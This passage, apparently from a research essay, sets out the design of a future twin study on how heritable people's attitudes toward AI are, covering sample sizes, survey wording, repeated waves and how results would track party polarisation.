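The next study would need more twins, about 700 identical and 700 fraternal pairs, to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a heritability of 26% from zero. This assumes that twins' opinions about AI are correlated about as strongly as their opinions about nuclear power. With only 500 pairs of each kind, the standard error would be about 11 percentage points, and an estimate of 26% would have a 95% confidence interval of about 4% to 48%. Enough twins already take part in research. The study of media use had 2,886 identical and 4,858 fraternal pairs, which would reduce the standard error to about 4 points.

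The survey should ask separately about jobs, loss of control, extinction and slowing AI down, which would show whether heritability differs between these topics. Half the statements should be favourable to AI and half unfavourable, so that a habit of agreeing with statements isn't mistaken for an attitude to AI. The survey should also have a "not sure" option.

Twins should also answer similar questions about other subjects, such as nuclear power, the government and immigrants. If the same genes explained negative answers about AI and all these subjects, there would be little reason to think people inherit an attitude to AI in particular. Including non-twin siblings and parents would help separate the effects of genes from those of upbringing.

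It would be best to survey the same people at least three times, to separate lasting opinions from guesses. Rasmussen and colleagues' ten-year survey of twins' political views shows that this is feasible.

To test the claim about educated people, researchers would have to measure schooling, political knowledge and knowledge of AI separately. If the gap between well-informed and less informed twins were as large as the 42 points in Minnesota, they would need roughly 2,200 pairs (about 540 identical and 540 fraternal pairs in each group) for an 80% chance of detecting it. In practice they would need more, because in some pairs only one twin is well informed. Comparing educational groups would require far more twins.

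American parties are only beginning to take clear sides on AI, so surveying twins before they divide could make the test more informative by providing a baseline that nobody can collect afterwards. If the expression reading is right, opinions about AI should become more heritable as the parties divide, mainly among people who follow politics. If the reasoning reading is right, heritability among educated people should stay low.
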